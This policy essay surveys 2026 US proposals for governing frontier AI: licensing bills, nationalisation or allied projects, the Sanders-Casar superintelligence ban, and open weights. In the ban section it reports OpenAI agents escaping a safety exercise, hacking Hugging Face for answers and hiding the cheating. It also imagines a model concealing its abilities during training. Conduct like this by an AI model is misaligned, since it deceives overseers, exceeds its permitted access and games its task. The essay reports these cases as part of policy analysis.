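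The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act reply that it would apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, not to start-ups. That limit helps because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for an audit. But a regulator with about five companies to watch may develop close ties to all of them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could weaken that motive by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the evaluators itself.

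Capture can also make rules too soft, and critics saw this in Anthropic's draft. Publicity worked as a check in that case, since the company agreed to make changes after outsiders read the text.

Delay is a more practical worry. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers, including time to publish drafts and consider public comments. If licensing the first verifiers and completing their audits took another year, the first model would be verified about 18 months after the president signed the bill. Developers release new models every few months, so rules written for one generation would first apply to a much later one.

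Some duties could start sooner. Companies can report incidents without waiting for a licensed verifier, and an emergency power does not depend on a list of approved tests. Congress could also tell the regulator to set temporary standards and replace them as it learned more. These steps would not remove the delay, but the voluntary system has delays too, and the Super Intelligence Force cannot compel anyone to meet its deadlines.

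The hardest objection to answer is that inspectors would depend on the companies for information. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX airliner. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could similarly end up relying on test results that the developer chose to produce, about a model that only the developer fully understands.

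Boeing's case also shows that a regulator with legal authority can still act after it has been wrong. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months and made Boeing fix it. Drug regulators depend on company data too, but they can demand another trial and refuse approval until they get it, which gives companies a reason to explain themselves.

An AI inspectorate would need access to unreleased models and enough skilled staff to examine them. The June draft offered CAISI $100 million a year, partly to build and oversee the audit programme. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, having the government run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. That looks right for the first few years, if the government can pay enough to recruit the staff. Drug trials and crash investigations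 also rest on decades of agreed methods. AI evaluation has no equivalent yet, so a regulator with full access could still not know which results should lead it to refuse approval.

### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has passed a chamber. The SAFE AI Act is at the earliest stage. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Beyer has asked experts for comments. The MONITOR Act is days old. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

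These bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again in the new Congress. Democrats will have the majority there, according to Dille (2026), *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. That should help Schiff, Trahan, Beyer and Jacobs, because the majority party in a chamber chairs its committees and largely decides which bills get a vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also set out a framework of six principles, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

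Even with a majority, Democrats who want binding inspections will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has told AI firms to police themselves, can veto what Congress passes. Overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Many Republicans will ask for pre-emption of state laws in return for their votes, a bargain Obernolte and Trahan struck in June, when Republicans held the majority. Democrats can now hold out for a stronger federal standard or a shorter freeze on state laws, but developers will keep deciding for themselves what to release while the bargaining continues.

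## The case for governments running development themselves

A licensing agency gets most of its information from the companies it inspects. A government that built frontier models itself would have the test results, staff who understood them and the authority to stop work. Supporters of government development think a technology that could decide wars or end self-government is too dangerous to leave with companies, however well regulators inspect them.

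Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument famous in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage, no start-up was fit to handle it, and the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI (quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse). The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

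The basic argument is that private companies should not hold the power that advanced AI could give them. Shareholders elect directors to make money, and the public can't vote those directors out. If a model could cripple another country's defences or help a faction stay in office illegally, its owner would have a kind of power that democracies otherwise reserve for elected governments. American companies, for example, make parts for nuclear weapons but don't own the weapons.

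A state can also protect model weights better than a company can. RAND sorts defences into five levels. The third is likely to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company then met it. Keeping out a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth level, which may require staff to be citizens. A private American employer can't insist on citizenship unless the government requires it.

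Cost was a stronger argument for government development in 2024 than it is now. Belfield expected the price of a frontier training run to rise from $10–100 million to $10–100 billion within a decade, and the computers for it to cost about ten times as much as the run itself. Aschenbrenner imagined a trillion-dollar cluster that used a fifth of American electricity. Such sums may still be too large for any company, but investors have kept funding development so far.

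The most important safety argument is that a state could slow down, which is hard for a company with rivals to do alone. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was getting ahead. A single government project would have no competitor at home, so it could set one list of dangerous abilities and stop whenever a model showed one of them, though it would still have competitors abroad.

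### Who wants it in 2026

In October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), describing AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out, so he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare".

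Sanders wants the public to own a half stake in AI companies, partly on grounds of fairness. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* argues that companies trained their models on billions of books, songs and photographs, so the public helped create the wealth. Trump is also interested in public stakes. He said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

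Altman has reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by early July, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

These people want different things from the state. The Commission wanted to reach AGI sooner. Sanders wants the public to be able to refuse uses of AI that would destroy jobs, and Ackerman wants to take a weapon away from its owners. Someone who supports a government project because it could slow down may find that the politicians who create it want it to go faster.

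### Forms of government control

Governments could take over some or all of AI development. The possible arrangements differ most in who would hold the model weights and who could halt a training run.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who can order training stopped | Who is answerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts or a small stake | The company | The company; the government can only cancel its own orders | The company's directors, to shareholders |
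| Half ownership, as in Sanders's bill | The company | The directors, under pressure from a public commission | The directors, and commissioners whom the president names and the Senate confirms |
| Compulsory orders | The company, unless the order covers them | The president, indirectly, by claiming the compute | The president, to Congress and the courts |
| Single national project | The government | The president or the project's board | The president, to voters and Congress |
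| Allied partnership | The project, at sites in the United States | Mainly the US government | Each government, to its own voters |
| Joint international laboratory | The laboratory, for its members | A council of member states | The member governments together |

Despite its name, the Commission's proposal belongs near the top of the table, because it would have relied largely on multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would have kept their models.

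Sanders's bill goes further. Any AI company whose annual sales exceed $200 million would owe a one-time 50% tax and would pay it in shares instead of cash. Sanders estimates that this would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could "block decisions that hurt the American people" (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*).

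That power would be indirect, because shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large matters such as mergers, but not on whether to continue a training run. With exactly half the votes, the commission could defeat a resolution but couldn't pass one alone. It would need directors willing to order a stop to a run.

Ownership would also give the public a financial interest in the companies' growth. The bill would allow the fund to pay out 5% of the stock's value each year, starting at about $1,000 a person by Sanders's estimate, so a long safety pause that lowered the share price would shrink the payments. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could pay for one with other money. Altman's 5% stake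 would give the government a smaller financial interest and almost no control.

The Defense Production Act would let a president claim compute without owning anything, though Belfield describes its main power more narrowly, as making companies fill government orders first. A president who wanted to take over and run Anthropic or OpenAI would be much safer legally with a new law. When President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a law Congress had already passed, and the government ran them until 1920.

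Even with a law, a full national project would be hard to start. Belfield thinks nationalisation is very unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. The Constitution requires "just compensation" for property the government takes, and Ackerman's bus fare would not meet that standard. When Belfield wrote, technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value, and he doubts any government would risk a crash by cutting them off from AI profits.

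The closest the US government currently comes to running AI development itself is the Genesis Mission, a science programme that Trump launched in November 2025. It brings together 15 federal agencies, industry and the national laboratories, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government web page. Huxiu's *The US Formally Launches the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that officials liken its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In July the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, and the White House put federal funding at over $5 billion. The projects use AI to study subjects such as nuclear energy and new materials, but the programme does not give the government a frontier model of its own.

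### Partnerships between countries

Belfield prefers an allied partnership, in which the US government, friendly democracies and the leading Western companies would pool money and train frontier models together. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft, and allies that pay more get earlier access and more of the work. He puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion and concedes that it is notorious for overruns.

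The allies would bring chipmaking capacity as well as money. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the chips. Those countries could threaten to form a project without the United States, though Belfield doubts Asian governments that depend on American protection would carry out the threat.

A joint international laboratory could include rivals as well as allies. People often call this idea "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote on the governing council. CERN became necessary when particle accelerators grew too expensive for any one small European country, and the same may be happening with training clusters. But CERN's discoveries have little direct military use, while frontier AI matters a great deal to national security. Belfield thinks a laboratory shared by the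 United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, both for that reason and because the risk of espionage and stolen models is very high.

Technology might reduce some of that distrust. Elsewhere in the paper, Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. In a shared laboratory, this would give each member a veto over starting a run but would not stop anyone from stealing a finished model.

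### Seven safety features for a national project

Most advocates of a government project say little about how to run it safely. Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper has the most detailed plan. She drew it up with the help of semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, which means she prepared questions but let the conversations go where they led. She does not give the number of interviews or set out where the experts disagreed, so the paper is better evidence of what a careful project might look like than of any consensus. It has seven features:

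- Reporting rules that take bad news from technical staff to the top. Her model for emergencies is CRITIC, a system for getting urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one.
- Procedures for pausing, with limits on dangerous abilities written down in advance.
- A civilian board of technical experts, with power from Congress to refuse permission for new training runs and for internal deployment.
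- An audit team that tests whether the safety measures work, and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division that tracks foreign progress and plans for crises, including stolen weights and an attempted coup by people inside the project.
- A laboratory that develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
- A plan for automated research, with a cap on how much AI may speed up the project. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much reviewing to keep up.

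Hastings-Woodhouse would let even a junior technician stop a training run. The technician would contact one duty officer, who would have had no dealings with the model and so could not be under its influence. The officer would halt the run at once, and the technician would then have perhaps an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. A credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

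Restarting would be harder than stopping. The staff would have to give the board a safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use), and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause, and should accept the delay.

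Her plan conflicts with the Commission's on this point. If a president had told the country that it was in a race for AGI, a board that kept refusing permission would come under great pressure to relent. A statute could protect the board members' jobs, but Congress could amend it. The rules would work best in a project whose founders had said from the start that it might stop.

### Comparing a national project with an allied one

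Belfield ranks three kinds of project by seven criteria, with 1 as the best.

| Criterion | What it means | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and it shares the benefits widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Outsiders can't steal the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | The project deploys nothing until tests show it is safe and aligned | 3 | 2 | 1 |
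| Non-adversarial | It does not set off a race that leads to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The people in charge are unlikely to turn the AI against others' rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgments, which he offers as a contribution to a debate. They don't show how far apart the options are. If the allied partnership has almost no chance of happening, its five first-place ranks matter little.

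Suppose that halfway through a training run, staff find signs that a model is hiding some of its abilities. In a national project, a few dozen Americans might know. They could stop the run within minutes and keep the problem secret from China, which is a security advantage. But if the president feared losing the race and wanted to carry on, few people outside the chain of command could object.

In an allied project, officials in London and Tokyo would probably hear about the finding too. They could ask to see the evidence and threaten to withdraw their money or engineers. That makes a reckless restart less likely, and a secret plan to use the model against another country harder to organise. But more people could also leak or sell the finding.

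The allied project's safety advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and mostly inform or consult its allies, so their influence would depend on whether they could do without the partnership. He also assumes that the partnership would have a comfortable enough lead over China to take its time. With a narrow lead, the allies might be as impatient as the US government.

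### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze also rejected the comparison in a Financial Times column, published in Arabic translation as *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026).

The Manhattan Project gives little support to the claim that a state will slow down. Fear of a German bomb drove the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the project's leaders accepted a small risk that the test would ignite the atmosphere, and that several of its scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on bad estimates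 of German and Soviet progress.

Its security also failed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. The Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, whereas a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished product, though the spy's government would need computers to run it.

The government also started the Manhattan Project with no established industry to work around and only one product to make. Frontier models already have commercial customers all over the world, so a national project would have to take over those services, leave them with the companies or shut them down. Even then, the government relied on outside organisations for the Manhattan Project. DuPont built the plutonium reactors and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. An AI project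 would probably rely on outside organisations too, which makes the line between a national project and a very large set of contracts less clear than the name suggests.

Defenders of government-run development can make most of their case without the comparison. They only need to show that a state can own a dangerous technology and govern it tolerably well. They can point to the United States, which has owned nuclear weapons for eight decades without giving any private company a say in their use.

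### Competition, scrutiny and talent

Thierer's warning that state control would stifle competition applies most strongly to a single project. If its managers chose the wrong method, there would be no rival to show them the mistake. A government could address this by running more than one laboratory. The US government set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, partly so that it would compete with Los Alamos. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, proposes the opposite of a single project, with all AI research made public and dozens of companies allowed to catch up with the leaders.

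Scrutiny is harder to replace. At present, a worried employee can speak to a reporter, and outside evaluators can publish criticism of a company's tests. In a classified project, the employee might go to prison and the evaluators would need permission. Belfield adds that secrecy helped produce the American panics of the 1950s over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", when officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse's answer includes a special inspector general and a dissent process that lets worried employees stay anonymous while someone else speaks for them. Those would help, but the same officials would still control the classified information and decide how much of it Congress saw. An even greater danger is that they would abuse a state monopoly.

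A national project could also frighten other countries. Belfield thinks a rival that expected to lose the race could submit, negotiate, or try to stop the project through sanctions, sabotage or force. Supporters can answer that private ownership of American AI companies is unlikely to reassure China, especially when the White House makes leading the world in AI a top priority. A government with one project could also offer to stop it as part of a deal, if each side could check that the other was complying.

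Keeping the staff may be the most immediate problem. Belfield says the strictest security could involve background checks that cover finances and sexual preferences, approval for trips to conferences, and work in cramped rooms without windows or personal phones. He expects this to hurt recruitment and slow research. Many of the leading researchers in the United States were born abroad, some in China, and a citizenship rule would exclude people who now build the models. Researchers also receive much of their pay in company shares, which a government would have to match another way.

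The same security rules would also drive people away from private companies if the government imposed them there. A government project that relied on contractors could pay more than civil service salaries, and it might need fewer people as AI agents took over more of the research. A smaller staff would make hiring easier but leave fewer people inside the project who understood the work well enough to object.

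A government can prepare for some of this without committing to a takeover. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommended in September that the United States keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop next. RAND's strategy includes better knowledge of where compute is, more regulatory expertise and emergency plans. A president who had to take over a training run in a crisis would need all of these, as well as engineers already familiar with the system.

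## The case for forbidding superintelligence until it can be controlled

A government takeover would change who trains the most capable models. People who want to forbid superintelligence think it would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
2. If someone builds one and loses control of it, people may never get a chance to correct the mistake.
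3. The benefits of having one soon are not worth that risk.
4. So nobody should build one until there is good evidence that people can control it.

Supporters of a ban often leave out the premise about benefits, but their conclusion depends on it. Someone could accept that a superintelligence might permanently escape human control and still think the risk is small enough to take in order to cure most diseases.

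Supporters disagree about how likely a disaster is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades, is among the most pessimistic. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, has a similar view. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Scholz and Cerón Uribe both endorsed a ban. Even a one-in-ten risk of disaster can justify a ban if everyone's life is at stake.

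The evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence comes from failures with weaker systems. More than a thousand OpenAI agents got out of a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The incident suggests that developers are not ready for anything much more capable. It doesn't prove that control is impossible, but the argument for forbidding superintelligence until it can be controlled doesn't require that.

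This position differs from ordinary safety regulation because of the worry that a mistake would be irreversible. The FAA could still ground the 737 MAX after the crashes. If a superintelligence had copied itself widely and could out-plan the people looking for it, they might not be able to shut it down and try again.

People who want to forbid superintelligence until it can be controlled think it is too early to ask who should control it. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* that such systems would "absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, a company or government that won the race to own one could not keep control of it. It would still matter who controls less capable AI. Sanders, for example, wants to forbid superintelligence and also wants the public to own half of the AI companies.

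### The Statement on Superintelligence and the draft treaty

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It is one sentence long and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in".

The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has since listed 71,390 signatures. The Statement's brevity probably helped attract signatories, since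 they didn't have to agree on who would enforce the ban or where it would start.

The condition about the public concerns authority more than safety. Even if every expert agreed that people could control a superintelligence, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because it would put most people out of work. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, renewed its call in August 2026 with *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*.

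MIRI has tried to work out what a worldwide ban would involve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications. The two countries would need ways to check each other's chips and data centres.

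The cap on training is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and companies have already trained many models that exceed the cap. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters warn that they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

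### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. Sanders presents it partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause scaling up its models if they outpaced its safeguards.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" people across a broad range of tasks.

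Both versions set a lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because neither requires a system to be far ahead of people. They also leave unclear which humans to compare it with. Today's best models might already qualify on most written tasks if compared with an average adult, but far fewer would if compared with the leading expert in each field.

The bill would also ban any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It lists six, including the ability to:

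- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions.

The bill would also set up strict licensing for AI below the level of superintelligence. It would immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those whose training takes 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

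If the end of the pause depends on staffing, the president has a lot of power over how long it lasts. A president who disliked AI could keep the pause going for years by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted development to resume could quickly appoint friendly officials who wrote lenient rules.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

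### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six traits, and its sponsors said in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

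The bill's wording largely supports Schlangen. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed they could hack and deceive.

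The sponsors' best defence is that the bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. A court might decide that a chatbot telling a small lie doesn't meet that description. But the bill lists deception as an example, so a developer would be unwise to rely on a court reading it that way.

The sponsors may well want the bill to cover current frontier models, since they think those models are already out of control. But a ban on possession covers much more than a pause on development, because a business that runs its own copy of a capable open-weight model also possesses it. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a firm that knew what its copy could do might be at risk. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could affect many people outside the frontier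 companies.

The bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, according to Stan. That would be a more workable rule. A trait on the list could trigger an inspection, and a ban could follow if the developer could not remove or contain the trait.

Schlangen also objects to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less convincing, because governments don't wait for an accident before forbidding people to keep plutonium or nerve gas. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how dangerous the models are.

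### Casar's narrower ban

In November, Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He said a "skinny bill" on this would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. Such a bill could leave existing products on sale, which would make it easier to support than the September bill.

It also targets the process that worries supporters of a ban most, in which each model helps build a better one faster. That process could take a developer from a system its staff can manage to one they can't in much less time than regulators need to react.

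When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill. The bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a narrow law would need its own definition. AI already writes code and runs experiments at the leading companies, and banning all such help would stop most of their current work. Congress could instead forbid companies to let a model design and train its successor without human approval, but a company might comply by having an employee approve proposals that nobody had read closely. A cap on how much AI may speed up research, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse suggested for a national project, would be harder to evade but would need a reliable measure of the speed-up.

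### What the public wants

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, reported in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. People who hold that view may still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence more directly in a survey of 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 5% supported the status quo. The 64% includes people who want a temporary ban and people who want a permanent one, so support for either ban alone is lower. The institute was about to publish the Statement, which gave it an interest in the result.

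Public support for a pause on AI research depends somewhat on how the question is worded. In April 2023, YouGov found that between 58% and 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the question. That month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 people a more neutrally worded question and still found about twice as many in favour (51%) as against (25%).

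These answers show which way people lean when asked, but not how much they care or what they would give up. A voter who supports a ban may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Support might fall if the question mentioned a delay to new medicines or a Chinese lead, and it might rise after another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

The government's new name for AI complicates future polls. Someone who has heard Trump call all AI "Super Intelligence" might think a question about banning superintelligence includes the chatbot on their phone. Pollsters would have to define the term in the question, and the definition would influence the answers.

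### Forgone benefits

Even a ban that worked perfectly would delay any benefits of superintelligence. If superintelligence could cure cancer, each year of delay would mean millions of deaths that it might have prevented. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, a reply to an earlier proposal by Sanders for a moratorium, argues that new technology raises productivity and creates better-paid jobs, and that a country that stops investing in it is choosing decline.

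Supporters reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* says that AI tools could help solve the world's most pressing problems, and Casar spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. This reply supports the Statement better than it supports the bill or MIRI's treaty. The Statement would let companies keep improving their tools as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, but the bill would pause many of the models medical researchers might want to use next. MIRI's treaty would hold general-purpose AI at roughly its present level while the treaty was in force.

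### No agreed test for lifting the ban

The Statement does not define "broad scientific consensus". It could mean 60% of AI researchers or 95%, and nobody has decided who would count them or whether company employees would be included. A ban meant to be temporary could also last indefinitely, because the most direct way to find out whether people can control a superintelligence is to build one, which the ban would forbid.

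If experts still disagreed after 30 years about whether a machine might kill everyone, many supporters would take the disagreement as a good reason to keep waiting. They can also point out that scientists could learn a lot from weaker systems. A developer that still can't reliably keep today's agents inside a test environment could work on that first. The MIRI proposal leaves the decision to an international body that could change the rules as knowledge improved.

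The bill avoids the problem by making its ban permanent, but this loses the support of some people who would back a conditional ban. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill because its ban was permanent and unilateral. Congress could repeal the law, but researchers and investors would have little reason to prepare for that.

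### Work moving abroad or into secrecy

Marcus also complains that an American ban would not bind anyone else. The Washington Examiner's piece claims that no serious analyst thinks China is considering a pause. If Chinese developers carried on, the world could face the same danger with less American influence over it. Casar acknowledged this criticism but reportedly answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. That answer supports regulating American companies but doesn't address what Chinese developers would do.

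A better answer is in the bill itself, which would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to keep others from building it. Supporters can also argue that a country that has stopped its own companies is in a stronger position to ask others to stop, and that if Trump is right that the United States leads China "by a lot", it could pause for some time before losing that lead. Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, would prefer an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

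Secrecy is a problem even under a treaty. Training a frontier model now takes large data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, and Scher and colleagues accept that such advances could weaken their agreement. Governments might have to lower the compute cap every few years, until it restricted universities and ordinary businesses with no interest in building a superintelligence.

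## The case for spreading control widely

A ban, licensing and a national project each need an authority to enforce them. People who want to spread control widely distrust arrangements that depend so heavily on one body's judgment. If a single company or agency decided which advanced models the world could use, its mistakes would affect everyone until it noticed them, and it might also abuse its position.

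When many developers build AI, a rival can test a model and publish its faults, and no company can charge whatever it likes or decide alone which questions AI will answer.

Supporters disagree about what to spread. Some want developers to publish the weights of strong models so that anyone can own a copy. Sam Altman wants everyone to have access to powerful AI, although OpenAI keeps the weights of its best models private. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to adopt AI slowly enough for ordinary institutions to stay in charge. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient.

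### Publishing the weights

Twenty-five companies and other organisations argued for open-weight models on 24 July 2026 in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included several developers that publish weights, such as Meta, Mistral and Reflection. Jensen Huang shared the letter in his first post on X and wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Fortune (2026).

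The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and which outsiders can inspect and repair. They argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also want customers to have more control. A hospital with its own copy of a model can store patient records on its own computers and keep using the model if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt.

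The software comparison is imperfect because nobody can read a model's weights line by line and correct a mistake, as a programmer can with source code. Publishing the weights lets researchers run useful experiments that they couldn't run through a chat window, but these reveal much less about a model than source code reveals about a program.

Many of the signatories had a commercial interest. None of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware). Cheaper open models could also leave customers with more to spend on hardware such as Nvidia's, as *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out. But *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the list later grew to 235 and included OpenAI, so at least one supporter had a closed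 model to protect.

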